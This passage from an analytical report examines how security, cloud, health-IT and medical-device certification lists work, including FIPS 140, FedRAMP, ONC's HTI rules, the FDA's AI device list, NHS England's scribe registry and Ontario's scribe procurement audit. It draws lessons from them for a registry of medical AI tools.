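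An accredited laboratory tests the module and sends a report to the programme, whose reviewers question the laboratory before they issue a certificate. The public entry lists the vendor, the exact versions, the equipment or operating systems used in the tests, the edition of the standard, a security level from 1 to 4 and an end date. It also links to a document explaining how to set up the module. Many entries warn that the validation holds only in an approved mode. An administrator who chooses the wrong settings therefore loses its benefit, much as an installer can misuse a listed lock.

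Each certificate has one of three statuses:

- Agencies may use active modules in new and existing systems.
- They should not buy historical modules for new systems, but may keep existing ones after weighing the risk.
- They may not use revoked modules.

On 21 September 2026 all the remaining certificates under the old edition, FIPS 140-2, became historical. Certificates under the new edition, FIPS 140-3, last five years. Gervis's *What Happens on September 21, 2026?* (2025) warned vendors that they would no longer be able to use the old certificates to support new federal sales. Allison's *What the FIPS 140-2 sunset means for DoD contractors on Enterprise Linux* warns that defence contractors with historical modules would have weaker evidence to show an auditor. Both writers work for companies that sell validated software and gain from the urgency. AMP Inc.'s *FIPS 140-2 Expiration Date*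 is less alarming and notes that the change doesn't automatically make existing installations unusable.

The historical status is a sensible compromise, because the modules were no weaker on 22 September than the day before and replacing them all at once would have been very disruptive. An AI registry could give a similar status to a triage program that no hospital should newly install but that existing users need a few months to replace. The registry would also need to state the reason, because a module can become historical when its edition of the standard has ended or when it relies on an outdated encryption method, and an official would worry much more about the second.

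### The queue for validation

NIST's *Modules In Process List* showed 181 modules under review on 30 November 2026, nine of them without details. The other 172 were all seeking validation to FIPS 140-3. Reviewers were working on 69 of these, and 52 were waiting for a laboratory to answer reviewers' comments, so the government isn't the only cause of delay. One of the 52 was a wireless module from Schlage, the maker of the magnetic lock.

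Another 13 were waiting for their review to begin. Nine had been waiting less than five weeks, but four disk drives from SK hynix had been waiting since 2025, one of them since August. Those four may not be typical, because no review starts until the laboratory has paid NIST's fee.

The dates show only when a module reached its current stage, so readers can't work out the total wait from the list. In recent years vendors have often reported waits of more than a year after laboratory testing ends. Modules still in testing appear on a separate list. According to NIST's *IUT List*, the programme has no detailed information about these modules and doesn't know when their reports will arrive. A vendor whose product appears on either list has applied for validation but has not yet obtained it.

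Meanwhile, vendors keep changing their software. Keyfactor's *FIPS 140-3* advises buyers to match the certificate to the exact version they run, "not just the product family." Google's encryption library BoringCrypto appeared four times in November's queue, at three stages, probably because newer versions had arrived before the reviewers finished with older ones. A user who always installs the latest version may therefore never run a validated one.

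This can force an agency to choose between a validated version with a known flaw and a repaired version without a certificate. The programme has a shorter validation route for repairs to published vulnerabilities, but the repaired version must still complete it. FedRAMP has relaxed the rule for cloud companies, which may use patched versions of a validated module before those versions are certified. That seems right, since attackers can exploit a published flaw within days. It also means that an agency should sometimes prefer a different version from the one on the certificate.

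Validation has also missed serious faults. In 2010 SySS, a German security company, found that it could unlock encrypted USB sticks from several well-known makers without the password. The sticks' FIPS certificates were correct, and the encryption itself worked. But the program that checked the password ran on the user's computer, outside the validated module, and always sent the stick the same unlocking signal.

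In 2013 the developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed that one of its modules had passed validation even though a random number generator in it could not run at all. Few people can have been using the generator, since it never ran. The developers decided not to repair it, partly because any change to the module would have required more validation work.

### Cloud services and FedRAMP

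The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) assesses the security of cloud services, which run on a supplier's computers, so it is the closest of the three to AI products that a hospital uses over the internet. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, runs the programme and its public marketplace.

A law passed in December 2022 requires an agency to check whether a service already has a FedRAMP authorisation before starting a new authorisation. If the service has one, the agency must presume that the existing assessment is adequate for its own decision. The head of the agency must still approve the service, and can demand more security if there is a demonstrable need. The law goes further than section 90.7 of the National Electrical Code, because an agency that wants to repeat the work needs a reason. As enacted, the law expires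 in December 2027.

FedRAMP's marketplace entry for a Google AI service, *Gemini for Government*, is short. It lists the service as certified since 21 January 2026, with two authorisations, in Class B ("Low"). FedRAMP explains that authorisations are letters from agencies approving the service, including those that reuse an earlier assessment, and that classes run from A to D according to the documentation and continuing reports required.

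The entry gives no version of the Gemini model and no error rates, because FedRAMP assesses how well a supplier protects the government's data. A federal hospital could learn from the entry that the service had passed a security assessment for low-risk information, but not whether the model summarises a patient's history correctly. The hospital would probably also need the service to have a higher class before sending it patient records.

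FedRAMP relies on continuous monitoring to keep its assessments current. Under the traditional rules, suppliers scan their systems for vulnerabilities every month, report what they have yet to repair, and have an independent assessor return each year. They also needed approval before any significant change. Rules introduced in 2025 let them make routine changes without notice and report moderate ones afterwards, and require advance notice only for changes that transform the service. Under these rules, an AI supplier could replace a model without harming security but still make the answers worse for users.

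The 2025 rules are part of a wider reform called FedRAMP 20x, which replaces much of the written documentation with automated checks. The reform also addresses an old complaint that companies needed an agency sponsor to enter the process, but agencies hesitated to sponsor a service that nobody had assessed. GSA's *AI in Action* (2025) announced the end of the sponsorship requirement for AI cloud services.

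AI companies have also moved up the queue for authorisation. In 2025 FedRAMP put ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's chatbot for large organisations, first on its list of priority services. The reasons included guarantees that OpenAI would keep customers' data separate, and demand from more than five large agencies. FedRAMP expected the service to complete authorisation by early November 2025, but at the end of December GSA was still planning to complete its first three AI authorisations in January.

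Knox Systems' *FedRAMP AI Prioritization* describes the priority route as taking 60 days, although most applicants fail to meet its six conditions. The ordinary route has often taken a year or more. Still, GSA (2025) reported 124 new authorisations in that financial year by late August, which suggests the programme can handle a fair number of products.

OpenAI later announced that ChatGPT Enterprise and its service for software developers had reached the Moderate level, which is above Low. Agencies can reuse the evidence, but they also need to check which features the authorisation covers. At the time, the government version did not yet include OpenAI's cloud coding service, though an employee used to the commercial product could easily assume it did.

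FedRAMP's legal duties don't guarantee that agencies check. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, surveyed 24 agencies in 2019, when White House policy already required them to use the programme. Fifteen said they didn't always do so, and one was using 90 cloud services that lacked FedRAMP authorisation. Agencies can also issue their own approvals, as FedScoop's *ChatGPT gets one step closer to widespread government use* notes, so they may be using services that aren't listed in the marketplace.

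An authorised service can also fail badly. In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email at the State and Commerce departments, although Microsoft's cloud email had FedRAMP authorisation. A federal review board blamed a series of avoidable errors by Microsoft. It recommended that FedRAMP be able to carry out special reviews of authorised services after serious incidents, a check that monthly scans can't replace.

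### Patient records and Medicare payments

The third list is the Certified Health IT Product List, published by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC). Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, expects hospitals and many clinicians to use certified record software, and they select the products they use on the list's website. If those products together meet the requirements, the website generates an identification number, which the hospital or clinician includes in reports to Medicare. A hospital that can't report successfully loses three-quarters of its annual increase in Medicare payment rates unless it qualifies for an exception.

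Certification is voluntary for software companies, but few could do without it. More than 96 per cent of hospitals and 78 per cent of office-based physicians use certified software, according to the National Law Review.

Each entry lists the developer, the product and version, the certification date and every function the certifier approved. It also shows whether the certificate is active, suspended, withdrawn or terminated, and records faults found in surveillance and what the developer has done about them. Minor new versions can inherit a certificate without full retesting, which avoids a queue like NIST's but makes the certifier rely more on what the developer reports. The list gives no application dates, so a buyer can't tell how long certification took.

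The check takes a clinician a few minutes and is nearly automatic, because the website won't generate a number for an inadequate set of products. But the number is only as reliable as the test behind it, and someone can copy it into a form without learning anything about the software.

eClinicalWorks, one of the largest suppliers of record software, showed how easy that test could be to cheat. To become certified, its software had to be able to use standard codes for drugs when sending prescriptions. According to the Department of Justice, the company knew which 16 drug codes the test would use, so it typed those 16 into the software instead of making the software retrieve any code from the full database. The department also alleged that the software failed to record some users' actions accurately and did not reliably check for dangerous combinations of drugs.

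Brendan Delaney, a technician who had worked on the software for New York City, reported the problems in a whistleblower lawsuit. In 2017 eClinicalWorks and three of its founders agreed to pay about $155 million, of which Delaney received about $30 million, without admitting wrongdoing. The government argued that clinicians had unknowingly made false claims for payment by reporting that they used properly certified software. It pursued the company rather than the clinicians, who could hardly have discovered the trick from the product list.

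The test was weak because it was small and the developer could see it in advance. Two other suppliers, Greenway Health in 2019 and NextGen in 2023, settled allegations that they had prepared special software to pass certification. An AI developer could do something similar by training a program on the evaluator's test cases. This would be harder to detect because nobody could find the equivalent of the 16 codes by reading the program. Evaluators can guard against this by keeping some test cases secret and replacing them regularly.

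In 2016, before the settlement, ONC strengthened its own powers with a rule that let it review certified products directly, require corrections, and suspend or terminate certificates (Federal Register, 2025). The rule also made more surveillance results public.

### The rule on AI disclosures

In January 2024 ONC issued its HTI-1 rule, which required developers of certified record software to explain the software's predictive tools, such as a sepsis alert. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on a medical AI blog, describes the 31 items that developers had to make available to users from January 2025. They included who built and paid for the tool, the patients it was meant for, its training data, its performance, and how the developer would monitor it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds that the information had to be in plain language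 and cover uses outside the tool's scope. Developers also had to manage the risks of the tools they supplied.

People often call this disclosure a "model card" or compare it to a nutrition label. It covers much of what a good AI registry entry would contain, but it is a self-declaration. The developer supplied the contents, and the certifier checked that the software could present them. The rule set no pass mark for accuracy, and a developer with no results from an outside hospital could say so. The cards were in the software, not on the public product list, so a hospital comparing products had to ask each vendor for them.

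In December 2025 ONC proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would have removed the requirement and cut 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reported that the agency cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI.

*HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) describes the final rule, released on 26 October 2026, as significantly scaled back. ONC removed 14 criteria, revised seven and kept 39, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026). But the rule still removed the AI disclosures and the duty to manage risks. Most of it takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's letter to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*, and the old requirements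 remain in force until then.

ONC's best argument is that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients. ONC also argued that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration and federal rules against discrimination. The department expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion, the present value of saving about $108 million a year indefinitely. That estimate covers the whole rule, so it doesn't show what the AI disclosures cost.

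The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of record software, welcomed several of the changes, though its short statement didn't mention the AI disclosures.

Most public comments on this part of the rule opposed it, according to Nonalgorithmic, and some replied that the cards were mainly for the hospital staff who choose and monitor software, not for busy clinicians. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI*, written before the final rule, makes the same case. It predicts that each hospital will have to devise its own questions for every algorithm. It also notes that many of the tools inside record software are not medical devices, so the Food and Drug Administration doesn't review them.

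California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also opposed the removal. In a letter to the department, the California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the cards to nutrition labels. According to HealthLeaders' *The Feds Want to Rollback AI Transparency Rules* (2026), Bonta argued that hospitals would find it harder to comply with anti-discrimination laws without the cards. A hospital can hardly check whether a program treats groups of patients fairly if it doesn't know which groups the developer tested.

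The opponents have the better argument about who needed the information. An inspector reads a lock's listing so that people using the door don't have to, and nobody would judge the listing by how many of those people had read it. ONC's evidence about clinicians doesn't show whether purchasing teams used the cards. A survey of those teams would have been more useful.

The cards had been compulsory for less than two years, and there is little evidence that they prevented harm. A hospital that treated a vendor's unchecked statement as an evaluation might have been worse off.

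Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals write the 31 items into their purchase contracts and ask for them again with every update. A large hospital system can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power. The national survey of predictive models suggested that small rural hospitals are also less likely to test a program on their own patients.

When ONC proposed dropping some older criteria, such as the one for recording patients' implants, it argued that developers were unlikely to remove functions their customers already used. That argument is weaker for the AI disclosures, because a developer has to write new ones for each tool and revise them as the tool changes. Some will keep disclosing to win customers. The Regulatory Review proposes more ambitious disclosures that software can read and that state which version of the tool they describe. Hospitals could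 then compare products automatically, although someone independent would still need to check the figures.

### What an AI registry could copy

All three lists have a legal duty behind them, but neither of California's new laws on AI auditors requires a hospital to look anything up, so a busy hospital may never do it. The 2019 survey of FedRAMP shows that a duty can be weak if nothing happens to those who ignore it. Medicare's duty is stronger because a hospital that can't produce a valid number loses money.

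There is also a single official list for each kind of certificate. An inspector looking up a lock may have to search UL's directory and then Intertek's, but a buyer who can't find a module on NIST's list knows that it isn't validated. The disadvantage is that one bottleneck or policy change affects everybody. A shortage of reviewers at NIST delays the whole industry, and HTI-5 will end the AI disclosures for nearly every American hospital on the same day. An AI registry could reduce the risk of a bottleneck by letting several licensed evaluators add entries to one list. Hospitals could protect themselves against policy changes by keeping their own copies of the entries they relied on and putting the most important requirements in their contracts.

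Finally, each entry has a status chosen from a few fixed values, which software can read. The health product list has an interface for other programs, so a hospital could check its certificates overnight and alert someone if one were suspended. Automating the check would take a little more work with NIST's web pages. Overnight checks would catch a withdrawn certificate much sooner than an annual review, but they would miss a changed model behind the Gemini entry because the entry doesn't identify the model.

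A hospital also has to be careful not to assume that several certificates together cover everything an AI program does. It could buy a program that summarises patients' histories, runs on a FedRAMP-certified service, encrypts its data with an active FIPS module and connects to certified record software. All three listings would be correct, but possibly nobody would have measured how often the summaries leave out an allergy.

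## Checking medical AI against a list

Suppose a hospital has to decide on two AI tools: a program that looks for fractures on X-rays, and a scribe that records consultations and drafts the doctor's notes. The fracture program is almost certainly a medical device, so a regulator should have a record of it. The scribe may not be a medical device, and the lists that cover scribes depend heavily on what suppliers say about their own products.

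### Looking up a device with the FDA

An American hospital would look up the fracture program in the FDA's *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List*, a public table of AI devices that the agency has authorised for sale. The table had 1,614 entries after an update on 4 September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs, a life sciences software company. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* gives the previous year's figure as 1,451.

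According to FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*, each row shows the date of the FDA's decision, a submission number, the device, the company, the medical specialty that led the review, and a product code. The submission number is the most useful because it leads to the FDA's record of the decision. For most devices, that record includes a public summary that states the intended use, which is the nearest equivalent to the scope of a listing. If the summary covers wrist X-rays of adults and the radiologists want to read ankle X-rays of children, the hospital will know within a few minutes that the authorisation doesn't cover that use.

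The product code works rather like UL's four-letter category codes. Carey's *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* reports that the most common code among 211 newly listed devices was QIH, for software that processes radiological images. Separate codes cover software that marks suspected fractures and software that only moves urgent scans up the radiologist's queue. A vendor could market any of these as AI for fractures, so the hospital should check which kind it is buying.

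The table has no column for the version, the underlying model, an expiry date or whether the authorisation is still in force. It gives no accuracy figures either. The public summaries contain some, but Carey notes that the FDA omitted most of the information manufacturers submitted.

### What authorisation means

The FDA says the devices on its list have met its "applicable premarket requirements" (AuntMinnie, *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices*). It says this includes a focused review of safety and effectiveness, and of whether the studies covered a suitable range of people.

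Most devices get on the list through a comparison with an earlier device. When the list had 1,247 devices, 96 per cent had come through 510(k) clearance, according to FDA Law Blog. For this clearance, the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. Every lock listed to UL 1034 has withstood the same pull and blows, but the manufacturers of two cleared fracture-detection programs may have chosen different devices for comparison and different X-rays for their tests. Both programs may be good, but a hospital can't tell from the clearances which one misses fewer fractures.

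Clearance is still valuable because government reviewers have examined evidence about this product for a stated use, and the manufacturer is legally required to keep reporting problems. The hospital doesn't need to repeat that review, but it does need to try the program on its own X-rays, since a model can perform much worse in a new hospital, as Epic's sepsis model did in Michigan.

### When a product isn't on the list

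A device missing from the FDA's list of AI-enabled medical devices may still be authorized, whereas a cryptographic module missing from NIST's lists isn't validated. IntuitionLabs reports that the FDA cautions that its list is "not a comprehensive resource of AI-enabled medical devices", because the agency finds devices by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries. If a manufacturer describes its program only as image analysis software, the program might never appear on the list.

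A device may also be too new to appear on the list. The most recent decision in the September update was dated 29 June, more than two months earlier. If the FDA hasn't published a device's summary when it collects the data for an update, the device has to wait for a later one. The hospital should therefore ask the vendor for the submission number and look it up in the FDA's main databases, which cover all devices.

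If the vendor has no submission number, the product may fall outside the definition of a medical device, as many tools in patient record software do, or the vendor may be selling a device illegally. A hospital can't tell which from the list, so it should ask the vendor to explain in writing why the product doesn't need authorisation.

The list is most helpful in radiology, which accounted for about 81 per cent of the devices in the update that Carey describes. A study of the list up to the end of 2025, reported in AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*, found that growth was concentrated in specialties that rely on images. Many other specialties with large numbers of patients had few devices.

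The FDA's list hardly helps with AI scribes, which companies in the United States generally sell without FDA authorisation. The Medical Futurist reports that by September 2026 the FDA had not authorised any device that used generative AI or a large language model. This is hard to confirm from the list. In mid-2025 the FDA was still working out how to identify devices with language model functions, and was encouraging manufacturers to mention them in their summaries.

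### Europe's device database

A hospital in the European Union would search EUDAMED, the EU's database of medical devices. After years of delay, four of its six modules became compulsory on 28 May 2026, including those for devices and for notified bodies' certificates. Manufacturers had until late November to enter devices they were already selling. Notified bodies have until May 2027 to enter older certificates, so for now a missing certificate may only mean that it hasn't been entered yet.

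EUDAMED handles software versions better than the FDA's list does. Each device has a unique identifier, and the Medical Device Regulation requires the manufacturer to assign a new one when a software change affects performance, safety or intended use. The regulation includes new or modified algorithms among its examples of such changes. A bug fix changes only a second part of the identifier, which EUDAMED doesn't hold. The hospital can therefore match a major version to its entry, but not the exact copy on its servers.

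The database wasn't designed to identify AI, however, and for most software it contains no accuracy figures. The separate EU database for high-risk AI won't supply what's missing, because providers have to register only the uses listed in the AI Act, which include emergency triage but not finding fractures.

### Model cards from developers

The Coalition for Health AI, an American association of health systems, technology companies and others, has designed a standard "model card" for developers of medical AI to complete. The card includes much of the same information as the federal disclosures for predictive tools in certified record software. In 2025 the coalition announced a registry where hospitals could find completed cards.

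Such a card would include several pieces of information missing from the FDA's list. But developers take part voluntarily and fill out the cards themselves. Hospitals will need the cards more after 28 December 2026, when the federal disclosure requirement ends, but developers will then have less reason to write them because they will no longer be preparing most of the same information for the government.

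### England's registry of scribes

An English hospital that wants an AI scribe, which the health service calls "ambient voice technology", can consult NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry*. The registry first appeared in January 2026, and by 8 October it listed 30 suppliers, from Microsoft to a company that specialises in dentistry.

The public page is a list of names. A few have a product in brackets, but most don't, so a hospital dealing with a supplier that sells several tools can't tell which one the entry covers. The page gives no version, standard, test result or expiry date. It states that "all assurance and decision-making sits with your local NHS organisation".

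More information is available behind the page. According to NHS England's *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* (2025), the notice that invited suppliers to apply, each must submit:

- a completed assessment against the health service's criteria for digital technology, with the certificates it calls for;
- evidence of registration as a Class I medical device, the lowest risk class, and of monitoring after sale;
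- a document on the model's accuracy, limits and bias;
- evidence of benefit in the NHS, such as a case study;
- prices, and details of how the tool connects to patient records;
- a video of up to three minutes for each function;
- a signed declaration about what the product can do.

A procurement office checks that the submission is complete, usually within two weeks, and gives feedback on the videos. Suppliers record the videos themselves, so a video shows that a function can work but not how often it fails. The notice describes the registry as a place where suppliers can "self-declare compliance". Suppliers are also responsible for telling the office when their products change.

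The registry is therefore more like a shared library of documents than a directory of listings. A hospital can ask for the accuracy document and the certificates without contacting 30 companies, and a supplier that couldn't produce them wouldn't appear in the registry. NHS England hopes the registry will reduce duplication between local health bodies. It should make the documents easier to collect, but each hospital still has to judge them for itself. Section 90.7 of the National Electrical Code is meant to avoid that repetition.

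NHS England could do much more with the material it already has. If one team read each supplier's accuracy document properly and published a page on its findings, every hospital in England could use them. Even adding the product's name, version and last submission date would help hospitals notice when a supplier's evidence was out of date.

### When a scribe is a medical device

The requirement for Class I registration became confusing in July 2026, when the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in Britain, published guidance on which scribes count as devices. *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter from NHS England and the MHRA to hospital leaders, explains the distinction. Under current law, a tool is a medical device if it is intended to support diagnosis or treatment, or to take clinical actions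 automatically, but not if it is intended only to transcribe and summarise conversations, draft letters or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review.

The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* notes that this departs from earlier NHS guidance, which required suppliers to have Class I registration to join the registry. The July letter confirmed that the registry would remain available but did not say what would happen to that requirement. Bird & Bird's *Ambient scribing in the NHS*, a law firm guide from the same month, told suppliers that they would generally still need to register their tools as medical devices. A hospital shouldn't assume that a listed supplier's tool is a registered device. It should ask the supplier for the registration, or for its reasons for not having one.

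The college objects that a summary always involves judgement. The software selects which parts of a conversation to include, and a doctor who later reads the note may base a diagnosis on that selection. The college also worries that the rule depends on the manufacturer's stated purpose, so two tools that work the same way could face different rules because their makers market them differently. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports that other doctors and patient advocates were dismayed, partly because doctors would have to judge the accuracy of products they had no training to assess.

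The college is right about summaries, since a missing symptom can mislead the next doctor as much as a wrong one. But Class I registration was already a weak safeguard, because manufacturers decide for themselves that a product belongs in that class and no notified body examines it. Losing the duties that come with registration is more serious. As Bird & Bird explains, makers of medical devices must monitor their products after sale and report serious incidents to the MHRA. If a scribe isn't a device, a hospital that wants to hear about faults found elsewhere should write those duties into the contract.

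A scribe can also become a medical device after the hospital has bought it. NHS England expects these tools to begin ordering medicines and tests, and tells hospital boards to review any new function that might change a product's legal status. Small practices may struggle to do this. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device*, a preprint on scribes available to British clinicians, describes a lack of support for people checking whether a product is properly registered.

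### How Ontario scored its suppliers

Ontario went further than England and tested the scribes. In April 2025, Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, launched a list of approved suppliers, initially 20, from which doctors and other health professionals could buy. A year later, the Auditor General of Ontario examined how the suppliers had got onto the list in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026).

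In the first stage, suppliers attested that they met certain requirements, such as having security controls and producing comprehensive notes. In the second stage, evaluators scored the suppliers that had done so. A supplier needed 371 of the 530 available points, or 70 per cent.

| Criterion | Maximum points | Average of the 20 approved suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 |
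| Privacy and legal controls, apart from bias | 120 | 83 |
| Security, including outside audits and risk assessments | 93 | 55 |
| Accepting the standard contract | 53 | 47 |
| Format of notes, including languages and multiple speakers | 47 | 43 |
| Interface, training and price | 28 | 23 |
| Accuracy of notes | 20 | 12 |
| Controls on bias | 10 | 6 |
| **Total** | **530** | **405** |

Accuracy was worth about 4 per cent of the total points. A supplier could earn more than twice as many by accepting the government's contract without changes, and eight times as many for its presence in the province.

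No criterion in the second stage had a minimum score. The Auditor General of Ontario observed that a supplier could therefore score zero on security, accuracy and bias and still pass. With full marks on everything else, the supplier would score 530 − 93 − 20 − 10 = 407, 36 points above the pass mark.

In practice, a supplier that scored nothing for security, accuracy and bias would have needed nearly full marks on everything else. The approved suppliers averaged only 332 points on the other criteria, which would not have been enough to pass. But an average approved supplier could have produced useless notes, lost all 12 of its accuracy points, and still passed with 393. Passing without a connection to Ontario was almost impossible, because a supplier with no points for its presence there could have scored at most 371 and would have needed a perfect score on everything else.

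If Supply Ontario had required a minimum score of 70 per cent for accuracy as well as overall, a supplier would have needed 14 of the 20 accuracy points, two more than the approved suppliers averaged.

Supply Ontario was running a procurement, not a certification scheme, so preferring local companies was a legitimate aim. But a doctor who sees "approved" beside a scribe will probably take it as a judgement of the scribe. An authority that wants to use a purchasing list as a registry should first find out what the points were awarded for.

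### What the two recordings showed

To test accuracy, Supply Ontario sent every supplier the same two recordings of simulated consultations. The suppliers ran them through their own software and sent back the notes. Medical professionals from two provincial health organisations then compared the notes with the recordings.

The notes from all 20 approved suppliers contained mistakes:

- Nine tools invented something. Some added a referral for therapy or a blood test that nobody had mentioned. The evaluators also found notes recording that there were "no masses found", or that the patient was anxious, when the recording included no discussion of either.
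- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
- Seventeen left out important details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes, and six did so in both.

An invented "no masses found" is particularly dangerous because it looks like the result of an examination. Another doctor might read it months later and decide the patient doesn't need another one.

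Two recordings are too few to compare one tool with another. A tool that makes a serious mistake in one consultation in ten would have an 81 per cent chance of getting through two recordings without one. A tool that made a mistake in one of its two notes could plausibly have a true error rate anywhere from about 1 per cent to 99 per cent. The results are more informative about the tools as a group, because all 20 made mistakes, which would be unlikely if mistakes were rare. But every supplier had the same recordings, so a single drug name that was easy to mishear could account for many of the 12 wrong drugs.

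The test was also easy to cheat. The suppliers processed the recordings in their own offices and signed a statement that they had not edited the notes. The Auditor General of Ontario found that suppliers did not have to demonstrate the software live, so a supplier could have run each recording several times and submitted the best note. There is no evidence that anyone did this, but if some suppliers did, their tools were less accurate than the results suggest.

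Evidence on other subjects was even weaker. Eleven of the 20 suppliers submitted no outside security report or certificate, and five submitted no assessment of security threats or of privacy risks. The rules let suppliers give a date by which they would provide such documents, and all 20 declared that they had them. When a supplier sent an outside security report, the evaluators checked whether it was on time and whether it noted any exceptions, but not whether it covered risks specific to AI. Suppliers had to describe their controls for bias but did not have to show any test results. They also confirmed that they kept patients' data in Canada, but nobody checked this independently.

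### The replies from government and doctors

Supply Ontario rejected the auditor's recommendation to give more weight to security, accuracy and bias. It replied that the mandatory requirements and scored criteria together already gave these factors appropriate weight. This reply is not very convincing, because suppliers met the mandatory requirements by attesting to them.

It accepted most of the other recommendations. Future purchases of AI will have minimum scores, and suppliers will have to provide the results of bias tests. Supply Ontario has also added a requirement for a yearly outside security report to all its current contracts for scribes. It agreed only to consider live demonstrations, and it will study whether scribes could require doctors to confirm that they have checked each note.

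Doctors defended the scribes. In *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings*, Henry Li, an emergency physician in Edmonton, told Glauser that the tests dated from 2024 and that models had improved greatly since. Li stressed that doctors remain responsible for checking every note, just as they do when they dictate one. Bolu Ogunyemi, president of the Canadian Medical Association, compared a scribe to a medical student whose notes the doctor corrects.

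The first point is a good reason to put a version and a test date on every entry. The models behind these tools have changed a great deal since 2024, so the auditor's figures and the original approval are both poor evidence about what the same companies sell today. Li helped develop a scribe for Alberta's public health service, so he knows the technology well but also has an interest in its reputation.

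The second point depends on how carefully doctors check. Nihal Haque, a geriatrician in Toronto, told Glauser that his scribe had written that a patient from Iran came from Iraq. In another note, it recorded that a patient who had two alcoholic drinks a week didn't drink. Haque caught both mistakes. But doctors can more easily spot a wrong word than remember a missing detail, especially at the end of a long clinic, and most of the approved tools left out details about mental health. A doctor's review is a poor reason to approve an inaccurate tool, though it is a sensible last safeguard for an accurate one.

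Refusing scribes altogether would have drawbacks too. Glauser cites an American study of 263 physicians in which the burnout rate fell from 51.9 to 38.8 per cent after 30 days with a scribe. Another study, at five academic medical centres, linked scribes to 16 minutes less paperwork for every eight hours of patient care. Doctors who want those benefits may use whatever tool they can find if their employer offers none. In September 2024, before Ontario had its list, a former hospital employee's unapproved transcription tool recorded patients' details at a meeting and sent the transcript to current and former employees.

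Buying from Ontario's list remains optional, so health organisations can choose a scribe that nobody has evaluated. The Auditor General of Ontario cited England as a better example, because the NHS then told hospitals in its guidance to use only scribes registered as Class I medical devices. Less than three months after the audit report, the MHRA decided that many scribes were not medical devices.

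### What Britain's commission recommended

The MHRA had launched the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 to get wider advice. The commission reported on 10 September 2026 with 44 recommendations. According to the MHRA's *What the National Commission’s recommendations mean for you* (2026), its central conclusion was that regulation should be more proportionate, follow products throughout their lives and involve the whole health system.

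HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports findings that affect how far a hospital can rely on an approval. The commission found that current rules suit products that are easier to assess "at a single point in time", whereas AI products may change quickly and perform differently from one setting to another. It also found that many AI products are self-declared as Class I, which leaves their risks and benefits poorly understood. It suggested that some of these products may need more than self-registration before use. This is a problem for the registry of scribes, which treated Class I registration as a qualification.

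The commission would have manufacturers, hospitals, professionals and regulators share responsibility. Contracts would set out which risks the manufacturer controls and which the hospital controls, so that front-line staff aren't left "carrying the full weight" after a tool goes into use. Manufacturers would report on performance more regularly, and the government would develop tools to help hospitals judge whether they were ready for a particular product. Hospitals would describe how they had deployed products safely and could read about what others had done.

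In the proposal closest to a registry, the commission wants the public to be able to search for safety information and reports of harm about a specific AI device, according to the UK government's *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). A hospital would learn more from such a search than from a list of suppliers' names, because it could see what had gone wrong elsewhere. But if the service covers only medical devices, it may not include the scribes that the MHRA excluded in July.

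MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026) describes how the government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October and set out first steps for each. The MHRA also opened applications for the next phase of AI Airlock, its programme for testing regulatory methods on real products. This phase will focus on monitoring devices after sale, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). That seems the right priority, since hospitals have few other ways to learn that an approved product has become less accurate.

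### What the hospital still has to check

The lists save the hospital a lot of work on the fracture program, but for the scribe they mostly help it draw up a shortlist.

| List | What the hospital can accept | What it must check itself |
|---|---|---|
| FDA list | The FDA authorised this device, on this date, for the use in its summary | The version on offer, later changes and recalls, and accuracy on its own patients |
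| EUDAMED | The manufacturer, the device's identifier and, once entered, its certificate and the certificate's status | Whether the device uses AI, the exact version, and accuracy |
| Coalition for Health AI's model cards | The developer's own account, in a standard form | Whether the account is true and up to date |
| NHS registry | The supplier submitted the required documents | The contents of the documents, the product and version they describe, and whether it is a medical device |
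| Ontario's approved suppliers | The supplier reached 70 per cent overall | Accuracy, security reports and bias, since a weak score on any of them did not rule a supplier out |

EUDAMED also shows whether a notified body has suspended, restricted or withdrawn a device's certificate. The other lists have no status field like the one in the Certified Health IT Product List, so a hospital using them has to ask the vendor whether any approval has been suspended or withdrawn, and should confirm the answer with whoever issued the approval.

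The hospital can test a scribe better than Ontario did without spending much. It could prepare recordings of 60 consultations typical of its own clinics, either simulated or real and used with patients' consent. They should include strong accents, interpreters, patients who mention something important in passing, and drugs with similar names. Its own staff should run the software once on each recording. A clinician should then compare each note with the recording and count invented details, wrong drugs and omissions separately.

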